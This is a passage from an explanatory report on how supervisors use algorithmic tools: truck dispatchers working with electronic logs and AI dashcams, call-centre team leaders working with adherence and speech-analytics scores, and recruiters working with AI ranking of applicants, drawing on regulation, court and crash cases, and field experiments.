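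### A load that will arrive half an hour too late

Drivers who carry goods may drive for up to 11 hours within the 14 consecutive hours after they come on duty. They must then take ten consecutive hours off. They also need a 30-minute break from driving after eight hours at the wheel, and they may not drive after 60 hours on duty in seven days or 70 in eight, depending on the carrier's schedule. J. J. Keller's *Maximum driving time for property-carrying vehicles* (2026) lists these limits. CivicShield's *What Are the Hours-of-Service Limits for Truck Drivers?* adds that FMCSA is testing more flexible rules in small pilot programmes in 2026 but has not changed the law.

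FCCR's *14-Hour Rule*, a trade guide, explains that the 14-hour rule limits only when someone may drive, though people often call it a limit on duty. A driver can still unload the truck in the fifteenth hour.

Suppose a driver starts at 6 am, spends four hours working at a loading dock and takes a half-hour break in the afternoon. By 5.30 pm the driver has driven for seven hours. The driver has four driving hours left, but the customer is three hours away and the 14-hour window closes in two and a half hours, at 8 pm.

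The delay at the dock has probably already cost the driver money, because many truckers are paid by the mile. At 60 cents a mile and 50 miles an hour, a driver would have earned $120 in four hours on the road. Unless someone pays for the waiting time, the driver bears that loss, even though the dock caused the delay. The dispatcher's choices determine who bears the delay's other consequences.

| Dispatcher's choice | Arrival | Who bears the cost |
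|---|---|---|
| Tell the customer the load will be late and let the driver rest | 6.30 am | The customer waits, the carrier may owe a late fee, and the driver spends a night on the road |
| Send a second driver to take over on the way | About 8.30 pm | The carrier pays for another driver, and the first loses the pay for the remaining miles |
| Urge the driver to go faster | 8 pm | The driver risks a speeding ticket, and everyone on the road faces a higher risk of a crash |
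| Urge the driver to continue after 8 pm | 8.30 pm | The driver risks a citation, the carrier risks a fine, and everyone on the road faces a more tired driver |
| Have the office falsify the log | 8.30 pm | The risks are the same, but an inspector is less likely to notice |

If the driver rests, the load will arrive at 6.30 am whether they park at once or at 8 pm, because the trip needs three more hours of driving and ten of rest. A dispatcher who insists on using every legal minute won't get this load delivered any sooner and may leave the driver looking for a parking space in the dark. The dispatcher does have some reason to prefer a late stop, because it lets the driver drive later the next day. A driver who parks at 5.30 pm and sets off at 3.30 am has to stop driving by 5.30 pm the next day, while one who sets off at 6 am can drive until 8 pm.

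Drivers can legally get more time only under certain conditions. FMCSA's *Hours of Service of Drivers* (2020) extended the driving window by up to two hours in adverse driving conditions, which include unexpected snow or traffic but not delays at a loading dock.

The rules also let a driver split the ten hours of rest. At least two hours off duty can pause the 14-hour window if the driver also spends at least seven hours in the truck's sleeper berth and the two periods total at least ten hours. If the driver in the example had been free to rest during the four hours at the dock, they could legally arrive at 8.30 pm and then spend seven hours in the berth. Because the driver was working at the dock, the dispatcher has a motive to ask for a log edit that records the work as time off, and the driver may have to refuse a request from the person who assigns the next load.

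### What the dispatcher knows and what the driver knows

When drivers kept paper logs, dispatchers largely had to take their word about traffic, delays and how many hours they had left. In *The Contexts of Control* (2015), Karen Levy found that electronic fleet-management systems changed this by giving remote dispatchers operational information in real time. Dispatchers could use the data to judge drivers' performance and to challenge what drivers told them about road conditions or their own bodies.

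*Data Driven* (Levy, 2022), a book on surveillance in trucking, includes an archived conversation in which a dispatcher used the company's system to message a driver who was apparently asleep. According to the trucking magazine Overdrive, the dispatcher asked why the driver wasn't getting back to work, in messages sometimes sent only a minute apart. Levy told the magazine that trucking companies value "the ability to predict things". A driver may know that a certain dock is always slow on Fridays or that the next truck stop fills up by seven, but this knowledge is harder to show on a dispatcher's screen.

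An electronic log probably weakens a driver's position before the legal limit on hours and strengthens it at the limit. A driver who is too tired to continue at 5.30 pm can no longer claim to be out of hours, because the dispatcher can see that two and a half remain. At 8 pm, when those hours have run out, the driver can point to the log as a good reason to stop. With a paper log, the dispatcher could have suggested writing down an earlier break.

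Deregulation and union-busting, as well as technology, weakened drivers' bargaining power. Phenomenal World (2022) notes in introducing Levy's book that deregulation and union-busting since the 1970s had already fragmented a well-organised and well-paid workforce. A driver with a strong union might find it easier to ignore a dispatcher's messages, whatever the log showed.

### Rules against coercion and harassment

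Federal rules forbid coercion and harassment of drivers. Coercion means threatening to take away a driver's work or pay to make them break a safety rule after they have objected. Carriers, shippers, receivers and freight brokers can all commit it. Only carriers can commit harassment, which means using information from an electronic logging device (ELD) in a way that the carrier knew, or should have known, would lead a driver to break the hours rules or drive while ill or tired.

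If the driver in the example says that continuing after 8 pm would be illegal, and the dispatcher threatens to give tomorrow's load to someone else, that is coercion. A dispatcher who orders an exhausted driver to continue at 5.30 pm because the screen shows two and a half hours left may be committing harassment. Under the law, the hours on the screen are therefore a maximum and don't prove that someone is fit to drive.

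FMCSA foresaw that drivers could be harassed, and its proposal for the mandate, *Electronic Logging Devices and Hours of Service Supporting Documents* (2014), had a chapter on protecting them. The measures included a complaint procedure, higher penalties and a mute function, which would help a driver whose dispatcher keeps sending messages at night.

Figures on how often FMCSA penalises coercion or harassment are difficult to find, so it is hard to tell how well the rules work. Inspectors can discover false logs at the roadside, and they recorded 58,382 such violations in 2025, according to Transport Topics' *CVSA Will Target ELD Tampering in May Roadcheck*. Coercion usually comes to light only if a driver reports the firm that assigns their work, so a low number of cases would not show that dispatchers rarely coerce drivers.

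Like Amazon's area managers, dispatchers face role conflict because they answer for late loads but also need drivers to trust them. Penalties on the carrier may not change this conflict if the carrier still judges dispatchers by how many loads arrive on time.

### Fewer hours violations, but not fewer crashes

The government expected the mandate to prevent 1,844 crashes and 26 deaths a year by reducing fatigue. Alex Scott, Andrew Balthrop and Jason Miller tested this with data from four million roadside inspections and all federally recordable crashes between January 2017 and September 2018. They compared small carriers, most of which had to install ELDs because of the mandate, with eight large carriers that had installed them years earlier.

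Drivers complied more with the hours rules. The University of Arkansas's *New Research Questions Benefits of Federally Mandated Truck Monitoring Devices* reports that hours violations fell by 43% at carriers with a single truck. But violations for unsafe driving, such as speeding and following too closely, rose by 26% there. Crashes rose by 11.6% at the smallest carriers and by 9% at those with two to 20 trucks, according to Heavy Duty Trucking.

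The researchers attribute this to drivers trying to cover more miles in the hours they had. In the example above, the customer is 150 miles away and the driver averages 50 miles an hour. At an average of 60, the truck would arrive at exactly 8 pm, and the log would show no hours violation.

In CCJ's *An alternative take on speeding violation rates under the ELD mandate*, Steve Bryan, head of the data firm Vigillo, said that speeding violations had instead fallen dramatically across the industry. He compared the eight months before strict enforcement began in April 2018 with the eight months after. His comparison had no control group, and only the earlier period included a whole winter. The researchers' design is better for isolating the mandate's effect, though eight large carriers may be a poor guide to how thousands of small ones would have fared without the mandate. Bryan did not dispute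 the researchers' findings on crashes.

The results provide little direct evidence about dispatchers, because someone who owns and drives a single truck often has no supervisor. They suggest that strict time limits can encourage speeding even when nobody at the office asks for it. A dispatcher who promises customers arrival times that leave no room for delays would add to the pressure to speed, even without mentioning speed.

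### When the office changes the log

Company officials were falsifying drivers' logs before the ELD mandate. Some earlier recorders let them change any part of a log. FreightWaves' *Profits drive log fraud in trucking* describes a case in which a man named Sisic admitted making thousands of edits to drivers' records. Prosecutors said the edits included removing driving time from the logs of a driver who had died in a crash.

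Electronic logging devices (ELDs) were supposed to make this much harder, but a fatal crash in Virginia exposed a way around them. In December 2022, a truck operated by Triton Logistics rear-ended a slow-moving bus at 65 to 70 miles an hour without braking, killing three people on the bus and injuring 20. *Rear-End Collision Between Combination Vehicle and Medium-Size Bus* (2024), the National Transportation Safety Board's report on the crash, concluded that the truck driver was too tired to react.

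Triton had a team to oversee drivers' hours. The team's manager said it checked logs and made sure drivers stopped in time. But the truck driver said that a driver who ran out of hours was supposed to stop and call the team, who would log the driver out and log in someone else. The driver could then keep driving, and the device would record the extra hours under the other person's name. Four former Triton drivers described a similar process. The manager denied creating logins for this purpose and said the extra login might have been a mistake.

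The device recorded the truck's movements accurately. Investigators added the fictitious co-driver's hours to the real driver's and found that this driver had been on duty for about 75 hours in six days. The driver had exceeded the 11-hour limit three times and the 14-hour limit four times.

Before the crash, inspectors had ordered 2.5% of Triton's drivers off the road, below the national average of 6%. False logs may have contributed to that good record. Triton later paid a $36,170 fine for several violations, including falsified records, and could keep operating.

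Drivers have made similar allegations against Extra Mile International, a carrier near Chicago with 207 trucks. Overdrive's *Chicago-area fleet Extra Mile International ran massive ELD cheating network, drivers allege* (2026) describes sworn statements by about six former drivers, who said they could get extra hours through a group on the messaging app Telegram. One said their dispatcher had told them to join it so the company could "fix" their hours. The carrier's managing partner said the carrier could not access the logs, but admitted owning the Serbian dispatch company that could. A company representative suggested that the drivers were disgruntled and had no proof.

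Requiring drivers to approve edits to their logs protects them and others on the road only if drivers want accurate logs and feel able to reject false edits. Drivers paid by the mile may welcome the extra hours an edit gives them, and drivers who don't want those hours may be afraid to refuse.

### The government's response in 2025 and 2026

Until recently, manufacturers could certify their own electronic logging devices with little scrutiny. In December 2025, FMCSA began checking applications against lists of devices it had revoked, but it did not require third-party certification (Lockridge, 2025, *FMCSA Cracks Down on Fraudulent ELDs With New Vetting System*).

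FMCSA has since removed many more devices. CDLLife's *Truckers back to paper logs as FMCSA removes 12 ELDs* (2026) counts 79 revocations between January 2025 and 20 May 2026. Lockridge's *FMCSA Removes 100-plus ELDs From its Certified Device Lisst* (2026) reports that the agency removed another 133 on 12 November 2026, the most ever at one time. FMCSA alleged that some providers let carriers call a support line to erase driving time and create fake rest periods while the truck was moving. Other logs showed trucks travelling at up to 130 miles an hour, which made the driving time look shorter.

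Wilkens (2026), in *The Hidden Problem Behind FMCSA's ELD Revocations*, reports that dozens of registered devices may share the same software platforms, so a carrier could replace a revoked device with one that has the same fault. Honest carriers also have to replace their revoked devices. FleetOwner's *FMCSA removes 121 electronic logging devices from registered ELD list* (2026) notes that they get 60 days, after which inspectors can order their drivers off the road.

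Since April 2026, inspectors have had to order drivers off the road if they find a log falsified by tampering (Overdrive, *ELD tampering officially an out-of-service violation*, 2026). In the first two months, roughly half of the states recorded fewer than ten of these violations (Overdrive, 2026). Tampering may be rare in those states, but it is also very hard to detect at the roadside. The penalty falls first on the driver, even if someone in an office changed the log.

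The Commercial Vehicle Safety Alliance, whose members inspect trucks, found that carriers cited for tampering with electronic logs in a three-day inspection campaign in May 2026 had a crash rate 55.7% higher than other carriers. Lockridge (2026), in *ELD Tampering Associated With Higher Crash Rates and Out of Service Rates*, notes that the alliance warned this is only an association. Inspectors also ordered more of the cited carriers' trucks off the road. Part of that difference probably comes from carriers that neglect safety in general, since falsifying a log doesn't cause defects such as worn brakes.

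*Steube, Taylor Introduce the GHOSTRUCK Act* (2026), from the Office of Rep. Greg Steube, describes a bill in Congress that would allow only people physically in North America to edit or annotate a log. Drivers would still have to approve the changes. The bill would make it easier to prosecute whoever made an edit, but it would not stop an office in Chicago from doing what drivers say an office in Serbia did. After the Triton crash, the NTSB recommended requiring an audit log of who changed driver accounts and when. That would help whether the changes were made in North America or abroad, unless the device's supplier was involved in the fraud.

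### AI dashcams and the fleet manager's review

Electronic logs record when someone drives, and AI dashcams record how they drive. One camera faces the road, and many systems have another that faces the driver. Software looks for events such as harsh braking, following another vehicle too closely or holding a phone. It may sound an alarm in the cab and send a clip to a fleet manager, who can dismiss the event or review it with the driver, which firms call coaching. The software also combines events into a safety score for each driver.

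The value of the manager's review depends partly on how many events are false alarms. Suppose a firm's drivers spend 100,000 minutes on the road in a week and hold a phone during 100 of them. The software catches 90 of those minutes but also wrongly flags one in every thousand of the rest, which is about 100. More than half of the 190 clips then show a driver who wasn't holding a phone, even though the software classified almost 99.9% of all minutes correctly. At a minute per clip, the manager needs more than three hours to check them. A manager who skips the review and coaches from the score alone will criticise many drivers unfairly.

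Independent figures from real fleets on false alarms and on how often managers dismiss events are hard to find. A high dismissal rate, like a high override rate in retail, would be ambiguous unless someone else reviewed a random sample of the dismissed clips. The federal procedure that lets drivers reject changes to their logs does not cover dashcam events, so whether a driver can dispute one depends on the firm.

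Dashcams can also miss dangerous driving. During the driver's time at Triton, the company's Samsara system had sent only two alerts about them, one for harsh braking and one for following too closely, and Triton warned the driver about both. According to Triton officials, the driver's safety score was above average at the time of the crash. The score covered factors such as speeding and traffic signals, and a driver who gets far too little sleep can still do well on those. Video from the truck's forward-facing camera showed it drifting repeatedly onto the shoulder in the three minutes before the crash.

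The NTSB nevertheless recommended that Triton make more use of road-facing and driver-facing video, having found that driver-facing video makes coaching more effective and can reduce violations of company policy. That seems reasonable, since a manager who saw a driver nodding off could have intervened even when the score showed no problem. But coaching would have done little about the main cause of this driver's fatigue if, as the driver said, Triton's staff were logging in a second driver so that the truck could keep moving.

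## Call-centre team leaders: supervising by schedule adherence and automated call scores

Call-centre team leaders can look up nearly the whole shift of the workers they supervise, known in the industry as agents, whereas fleet managers who review dashcam clips see a few seconds of a drive. The call centre's phone system logs every call and break and records what people say.

Software turns these records into schedule scores, which measure whether agents did the right activity at the right time, and call scores, which measure how well they dealt with customers. Team leaders have to act on both, and their own managers may judge them by the team's results.

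### How a long call puts an agent 24 minutes off schedule

Adherence is the share of scheduled time in which an agent did what the schedule listed. Conformance compares the total time worked with the total time scheduled for work, regardless of when the agent worked it:

adherence = minutes in the scheduled activity ÷ minutes scheduled

conformance = minutes worked ÷ minutes scheduled for work

NICE's *Adherence Report*, a guide to one supplier's software, describes an agent scheduled from 9.00 to 5.00 who works from 9.30 to 5.30. Her conformance is 100%, but her adherence is lower because she missed the first half hour.

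Agents can also lose adherence when a call runs into their break. Suppose an agent on a 480-minute shift has a 15-minute break scheduled for 11.00, but a call lasts until 11.12. The agent then takes the full break and returns at 11.27. The agent has spent the first 12 minutes of the scheduled break on the call and the first 12 minutes after it on a break. Those 24 minutes out of adherence reduce the score to 456/480, or 95%. Conformance is still 100%, because the agent worked all 465 minutes scheduled for work.

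In *Adherence best practices*, a discussion on a software supplier's user forum, Edn (2025) describes such an agent as "dinged twice". An agent who gave up most of the break and returned at 11.15 would be out of adherence for only 12 minutes and score 97.5%, so agents can score higher by skipping breaks.

Employers care about adherence because they schedule breaks to keep enough agents free at each time of day. AWS, Amazon's cloud-computing business, calculates that raising adherence by five percentage points gives an employer 24 more minutes from each agent in a 480-minute shift, or about 2,000 extra 12-minute calls across 1,000 agents. But the agent in the example lost five points and still worked as long as planned, so closing that kind of gap would improve the timing of breaks without adding working time.

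The score also depends on settings that agents may never see. Genesys, another supplier, describes an agent who arrives ten minutes late for an hour of calls and stays ten minutes late to make up the time. The agent's adherence is normally 50/60, or 83.3%. If the employer counts work outside the shift as a deviation, the score falls to 1 − 20/70, or 71.4%, which is lower than if the agent had left on time.

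### What a team leader may excuse

A team leader can follow all this live. AWS's *Schedule Adherence for agent productivity in Amazon Connect* describes a dashboard that marks off-schedule agents in red and shows how long they have been off schedule. Employers can set a tolerance of up to ten minutes, which would still not cover the 12-minute overrun.

Team leaders don't have to watch the screen constantly, because software can email them when, for example, adherence falls below 85% over the previous 15 minutes (AWS, *Amazon Connect now supports agent schedule adherence notifications*, 2025). For a single agent, a little over two minutes off schedule is enough to trigger that alert. If a call kept the agent off schedule for that long, the team leader would get the alert during the call.

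The records can show that a call caused the delay, but not whether the call needed to last that long. The agent might have been helping a confused customer or avoiding the next call. To find out, a team leader has to listen to the recording or ask the agent.

Excusing the delay usually means changing the schedule. In Genesys, supervisors can view deviations but not edit them, so someone has to move the scheduled break to 11.12. Amazon's software recalculates the score if someone changes the schedule within 30 days.

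Employers disagree about whether team leaders should be able to approve schedule changes. Clutterham (2025), in *How do you monitor agent adherence when schedules are changed?*, describes an Australian bank where the workforce coordinator, who maintains the schedules, gets up to 20 requests for corrections in a day. Team leaders often know best why an agent was late, but accepting the excuse helps them meet their own adherence target, so letting them approve changes "could be abused".

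One manager in Edn's discussion allows no exceptions and sets each team an adherence target of 85%. This manager argued that once an employer starts making exceptions, the score measures how well staff edit schedules. Another manager has staff check the previous day's records and move any break that a call delayed. That manager had withdrawn an earlier adherence measure because agents disliked it so much, but found that they accepted one with these corrections.

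A Genesys product manager advised forum users against correcting schedules after the fact, because delays tend to average out and edited records give a false history for forecasting. But delays average out only between agents who take similar calls. An agent who takes long calls every day will keep scoring below colleagues who take short ones, such as password resets. In March 2026, Melissa Palmer asked the same forum how to avoid penalising agents whose calls can run 30 minutes or more into time scheduled away from the phone.

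Coaching can lower the scores too. If a team leader takes an agent off the phones for an unplanned talk, the agent is out of adherence unless someone updates the schedule. The effect on conformance depends on what counts as work. Mitchell's *How to Calculate Conformance* counts training and one-to-one meetings because employers pay for them, whereas Genesys counts only time on the queue for calls. At one US health system in Clutterham's discussion, staff correct the record for a business need only if it lasts at least 15 minutes, so a ten-minute talk lowers the agent's score.

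Team leaders then have to explain the result to their superiors. The utility customer service division of Clearwater, Florida, applies its adherence target to supervisors instead of agents. Supervisors have to know whether agents' breaks started on time and, if not, why and what the supervisors did about it. This seems fairer to agents, who can't hang up on a customer to start a break, although supervisors under pressure may pass that pressure on to them.

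### How software scores a call

Speech analytics software evaluates recorded or live conversations, starting by turning speech into text. *The Janus face of artificial intelligence feedback* (Tong, Jia and colleagues, 2021) describes a system at a large Asian financial company, where agents phoned borrowers about overdue loans. The system converted each call's transcript into numbers that represented its meaning. It then measured how much the agent's words differed from examples of good practice and identified mistakes, such as vague information or an insult. For each mistake, it recommended better wording from the company's knowledge bank.

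Other systems also estimate emotion from word choice and features of the voice such as pitch, volume and speed. A report by Cracked Labs, a research institute, covers products that measure emotions and mood, including Cogito, which the insurer MetLife adopted for its call centres. These scores are harder to check than scores for phrases, because a transcript can show whether an agent read out the terms of a loan but not whether the agent sounded warm enough.

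An employer can combine the results into one score and alert the team leader when a call scores below a threshold. Suppose the employer gives up to 40 points for required phrases, 30 for solving the problem and 30 for tone, and sets the threshold at 85. An agent who says everything required and solves the problem but gets only 10 points for tone scores 80, so the team leader receives an alert.

### Listening to five calls or scoring all of them

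Managers at the loan company previously evaluated calls by listening to five of the 100 that each agent made in a day. Each manager monitored about 22 agents and so listened to about 110 calls a day. If an agent insults the customer in two of 100 calls, a random sample of five has only about a 10% chance of including at least one of them. Over 20 such days, that chance rises to about 87%. Managers who listen to samples will therefore probably notice a bad habit eventually, but they will usually miss an isolated incident.

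Software can score all 2,200 calls that a team of 22 makes in a day. A team leader who can listen to 110 calls a day would need 20 working days to hear them all, so most coaching would concern calls the team leader hasn't heard. If an agent disputes a score, the team leader has to find the recording and decide whether the score is right.

Scoring every call can make a random error less harmful. If an agent makes 2,000 calls in a month, one call wrongly scored at zero instead of 100 lowers the agent's average by 0.05 points. In a sample of 100 calls, the same error would lower the average by a full point. But averaging doesn't remove errors that recur. If the software often misunderstands an agent's accent, scoring more calls only makes the wrong result look more certain. A team leader can spot this only by comparing scores with recordings, and should include some calls that scored well.

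### Does AI coach better than a manager?

Tong and colleagues' experiment separated the quality of AI feedback from agents' reactions to it. For a month, 265 recently hired agents got daily emails about their calls. The company randomly chose whether AI or a human manager produced each agent's feedback and, independently, which of the two it named as the source. About half of the agents therefore got false information about who was evaluating them.

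Agents who received feedback from AI collected 12.9% more money than those who received it from managers. The company had limited the AI to five calls per agent per day, so the difference did not come from the AI reviewing more calls. The AI found about 24 mistakes per email, compared with 11 for managers, and recommended more ways to correct each one.

Agents who believed AI was evaluating them collected 5.4% less than those who believed a manager was. In surveys, they reported trusting the feedback less and worrying more about losing their jobs. Openly using AI still had a positive effect overall.

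The company reported an error rate below 1% in a pilot. If 1% of the listed mistakes were false, a manager with 22 agents would still have to deal with about five false criticisms a day. These managers also had an unusually simple job, because the human resources department decided on promotions and dismissals. Agents might react differently to feedback from a team leader who can also discipline them.

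Tong and colleagues found that telling agents their feedback came from AI did less harm among those with longer tenure, and they suggest that companies might use AI to coach veterans and managers to coach novices. This suggestion goes well beyond their evidence, because nobody in the experiment had worked at the company for more than seven months.

Combining AI with a manager may work better than using either alone. In *Coaching Sales Agents?*, Luo, Qin and colleagues (2020) ran three experiments at two financial technology companies. In the first, with 429 agents, AI coaching helped middle-ranked agents most. The weakest received more feedback than they could absorb, and the best were the most averse to AI. In the second, 100 low-ranked agents received less feedback from the AI, and their performance improved substantially.

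The third experiment involved 451 high- or low-ranked agents. Managers passed on the AI's feedback to some of them, and those agents outperformed colleagues who had only an AI coach or only a human one. The managers acted as algorithmic brokers, but unlike the Dutch intelligence officers, they apparently had specific findings to explain.

These systems predate today's language models, which can also help agents during a call. *AI and jobs* (2025), a review of research, cites a study in which an AI assistant for customer support raised productivity by 15% on average and by up to 30% among less experienced agents. The more often agents followed its suggestions, the faster they learned, and the benefit lasted when the tool was unavailable. New agents might therefore need less help from a team leader with wording and product knowledge. The most skilled agents did slightly worse in some respects,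 so a team leader who insists that everyone follow the suggestions could make a good agent's work worse.

### What workers in the UK and Greece blame

Workers subject to these scores often object more to the people using the software than to the software itself. *Decentering Technology in the Datafied Workplace* (Dencik, Brand and Metcalfe, 2026) draws on interviews with 34 call-centre workers in 2022 and early 2023. The 22 in the UK worked for the telecoms company BT or the outsourcing firm Teleperformance, and the 12 in Greece worked for Teleperformance.

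Call-centre workers described intense monitoring. One BT worker said that a call running three to five minutes too long lowered adherence, and another said that the number of targets had risen from 10 or 11 to as many as 16. In Greece, a worker recalled being told that she hadn't been very empathic and should lower her voice but speak faster. Managers there compiled league tables from performance data, which one worker said made colleagues compete instead of feeling like a team. Lloyd (2025), in *Digitalisation, Algorithmic Governance and the Limits of Workplace Democracy*, likewise observes that rankings in UK call centres can conflict with workers' own idea of good work.

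But the interviewees mostly attributed the harm to managers, company culture and the pursuit of profit. A worker in Greece said the pressure was "not from a computer" but from the supervisor. One at BT said a bored manager might suddenly decide to monitor a particular statistic. Another had heard from someone in human resources that managers who wanted to get rid of a worker would find a way to do it with the system.

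Team leaders were under pressure too. A BT interviewee who had worked as a supervisor said priorities changed every month depending on what directors told general managers, and that supervisors then had to put all their effort into the latest problem. A team leader who seems arbitrary to an agent may be following an instruction the agent never saw.

Dencik and colleagues conclude that debates about algorithmic management should focus less on technology and more on who uses it and how. The interviews support this up to a point, since workers under similar systems had very different experiences depending on whether their supervisors were lenient or micromanaged them. But the software also affects how much harm a harsh supervisor can do. A supervisor looking for a reason to punish an agent is more likely to find one among 16 statistics than among three. Many of the BT interviewees were union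 members, recruited partly through union contacts, and they may have been readier than others to blame management.

### Negotiated limits in Germany and Norway

If the harm depends on how managers use data, agreements about its use can help without removing the software. *Negotiating limits on algorithmic management in digitalised services* (Doellgast, Wagner and O'Brady, 2022) compared the call centres of two similar telecoms companies, one in Germany and one in Norway. In both, worker representatives protected workers' privacy and discretion from remote monitoring and scheduling software.

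According to Greco (2023), in *Research offers insight into AI protections for workers*, the German works council had a legal right to approve monitoring technology and used it to negotiate general rules. Management had to consult the council before buying new systems and outline its digital plans for the next two years. In Norway, management introduced software that could record workers' computer screens. When talks failed, the union went to the data protection authority, which ruled the monitoring illegal, and management returned to negotiations.

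Doellgast notes that Norway's data protection law covers all workers, while many workers in Germany have weak works councils or no collective agreement. But a complaint to an authority usually comes after the employer has bought the software. The German agreement could prevent the problem if the works council understood the software well enough to ask about it.

These limits, like those at LogisticsCorp, leave supervisors with less data on individual workers. Without a screen recording, a team leader who wants to know why a call took 20 minutes has to ask the agent, who may hide a mistake or explain that the billing system froze.

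Agreements can also reserve decisions for people. In October 2022, Deutsche Telekom and its group works council signed a general agreement on AI, the *KI Manifest* (2022), which mentions using AI to improve customer service. Hans-Böckler-Stiftung's *KI-unterstützte Prozesse im Personalmanagement* (2025) describes a later pilot agreement at the company that isn't specific to call centres. The agreement sets out which criteria AI may use in personnel management and leaves final personnel decisions to people.

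### When AI answers the customer

AI can now handle some conversations by itself, which gives ordinary agents a supervisory job. *Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) reports an August 2024 experiment on this with 647 customer service workers at Taobao, a Chinese online marketplace. Workers in the treatment group monitored AI that answered standard enquiries by text chat, and took over if problems arose. They also still handled other chats themselves. The control group handled every chat without the AI.

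Chats became shorter, but customers gave much lower ratings to those the AI was eligible to handle. Human intervention preserved quality when the software alerted a worker to a problem beyond its abilities. It worked less well when the software alerted a worker because the customer was already frustrated. In those cases, workers sent fewer messages and did less to look for information and offer solutions. Workers who stepped in on their own initiative, before the customer became too upset, had better results.

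The researchers attribute part of the difference to workers' lower effort. The effect of effort is hard to separate from the difficulty of the chats, because the experiment randomly assigned workers but not angry customers. Pay might also have mattered, since workers could earn a quality bonus on chats they handled entirely themselves, while pay for AI-eligible chats depended on volume. But the same pay rule applied to technical problems, where intervention worked well, so pay alone can't explain the result.

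Workers also paid closer attention to the chats that the AI couldn't handle, and service across all chats became faster without a material change in quality. However, less than 10% of chats were AI-eligible. Both the share that AI can handle and its skill have probably grown a lot since 2024. A team leader in such a centre would have to coach agents on when to interrupt the AI, and a score based only on finished chats would not show when an agent should have stepped in.

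AI's effect on team size is less clear. Just over half of the more than 350 respondents to a 2016 poll reported ten or fewer agents per team leader (Jones, 2016, *The Average Agent/Team Leader Ratio is less than 10*). Contact Center Pipeline's *Findings from the Frontline Supervisor Survey* (2017) gave a typical figure of 15, ranging from 11 to 18 over the year. More recent accounts are impressions rather than measurements. One practitioner told Contact Center Pipeline (2025) that team leaders had more agents each and were becoming part coach, part analyst, while another said only that the ratio may shift.

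AI could make teams larger or smaller. Suppose a centre with 150 agents and ten team leaders cuts 30 agents because AI takes their calls. Teams shrink from 15 agents to 12 if all the leaders stay, but grow to 20 if the centre also cuts four leaders. CX Network reports that only about 20% of the customer service leaders surveyed by the research firm Gartner had reduced agent numbers because of AI, and that several companies had made deep cuts and then quietly rehired.

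Even if a team stays the same size, its calls may get harder and longer as AI takes the simple ones, and longer calls lower adherence. A Genesys employee in Edn's discussion suggested a way to set a realistic target. An agent with a 450-minute shift might still be on a call when three scheduled activities start. At eight minutes per call, the employer allows 24 minutes for these overlaps, plus 30 for personal time and unplanned work. The target is then 396/450, or 88%. If the average call grows to 12 minutes, the same formula gives about 85%. If the employer keeps the old target, the team leader would have to explain a shortfall of about three points that the agents didn't cause.

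## Recruiters and automated ranking of applicants

A call-centre team leader who doubts an automated score can look up the recording. Recruiters, who select job applicants but usually don't supervise them afterwards, could similarly check a ranking by reading some of the applications near the bottom. But a single job can attract thousands of applications, and most recruiters have time to read only a small fraction of them, which software often selects.

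*Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that more than 90% of US employers use algorithms to screen or rank applicants.

### How an application reaches the recruiter's screen

Suppose a woman applies for a job as a payroll clerk. The employer's software first parses her CV, extracting her past jobs, dates and qualifications into separate fields. If her CV has an unusual layout, the software may miss a job or record the wrong dates.

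Applicants also answer knock-out questions, such as whether they have two years' experience. The software rejects anyone who answers no, even someone with 23 months. Here the software only applies a rule that someone at the employer chose.

The software then scores the applications that remain. One method uses a language model to turn the job description and each CV into long lists of numbers, called embeddings, that represent their meaning. If the job's list is a and the CV's list is b, the score is their cosine similarity:

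similarity = (a · b) / (|a| |b|)

The more closely the two lists point in the same direction, the higher the score. In *No Thoughts Just AI*, Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025) used this method to simulate CV screening with three language models and kept the top 10% of CVs. A high score means that a CV resembles the job description, but it doesn't show that the applicant would do the job well.

The recruiter sees the applications ranked by score or grouped by tier or colour. In Bommasani and colleagues' data, each position received 2,404 applications on average. At a minute each, a recruiter would need about 40 hours to read them all. One who has an hour and starts at the top will read 60. The ranking in effect rejects the other 2,344 applicants, even though the recruiter could scroll down at any time and the software may not have been set to reject anyone.

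This makes surveys about human review hard to interpret. Wilson and colleagues cite a 2024 figure that only 21% of companies reject applicants without human review. A company whose recruiter reads 60 of 2,404 applications might honestly count itself among the other 79%. Recruiters look further down shorter lists. Bommasani and colleagues cite research on smaller applicant pools in which people in the bottom half of the ranking made the shortlist 18 to 31% of the time.

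### Do people correct biased recommendations?

Recruiters may also copy the software's preferences among the applications they do read. Wilson and colleagues tested this with 528 people they recruited online in the United States. Participants read a job description and five CVs, and had four minutes to choose three candidates to interview. Four candidates had similar qualifications. Two of them were White and two were Black, Asian or Hispanic, as signalled by their names and club memberships. The fifth was clearly unqualified, which helped the researchers identify participants who weren't paying attention.

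Each participant made one choice without advice and three with recommendations from a simulated AI. The AI favoured neither group in one of those three choices, was moderately biased in another, and was severely biased in the third, recommending only candidates from one group. The moderate bias usually matched the rates the researchers had found in real language models or reversed them.

Without AI advice, or with balanced advice, participants chose White and non-White candidates at similar rates. When a severely biased AI recommended candidates for high-status jobs, participants chose candidates from the favoured group about 90% of the time, whether that group was White or non-White. Their choices matched moderately biased advice even more closely. When the moderately biased AI favoured White candidates for high-status jobs, in line with stereotypes, it recommended them 74% of the time on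 average, and participants chose them 75% of the time.

Participants had little chance of noticing the bias from a single choice, because an unbiased system that picked two of the four qualified candidates at random would pick both from the same group a third of the time. They also had no need to accept a weaker candidate to follow the AI, since all four were about equally good. The experiment is therefore strong evidence that people follow software's recommendations when choosing between similar candidates, but weaker evidence that they would reject an obviously better candidate on its recommendation.

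Distrusting the AI did not fully protect participants from its influence. Even those who rated its recommendations as poor were about 45 percentage points less likely to favour White candidates for high-status jobs when the AI recommended only non-White ones. Before screening, some participants took an implicit association test, which measures unconscious associations. They tended to choose candidates who didn't fit racial stereotypes 13% more often, but the individual comparisons were not statistically significant.

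The participants were not professional recruiters, who might be more careful when filling real jobs or more hurried when reading hundreds of CVs. In an exploratory analysis, hiring experience made no clear difference, though most participants had little of it. The researchers argue in Brookings' *AI’s threat to individual autonomy in hiring decisions* that rules calling for a human in the loop do not solve this problem. The experiment supports this argument where such rules rely on reviewers to spot bias one shortlist at a time.

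### Do recruiters try less when the software is better?

For *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, Dell'Acqua hired 181 freelance recruiters to review 44 applications each for a software engineering job and to select applicants only on their mathematical ability. He built the applications from an international survey that had tested people's skills, so he knew whether each decision was right. Recruiters could earn a bonus for accuracy.

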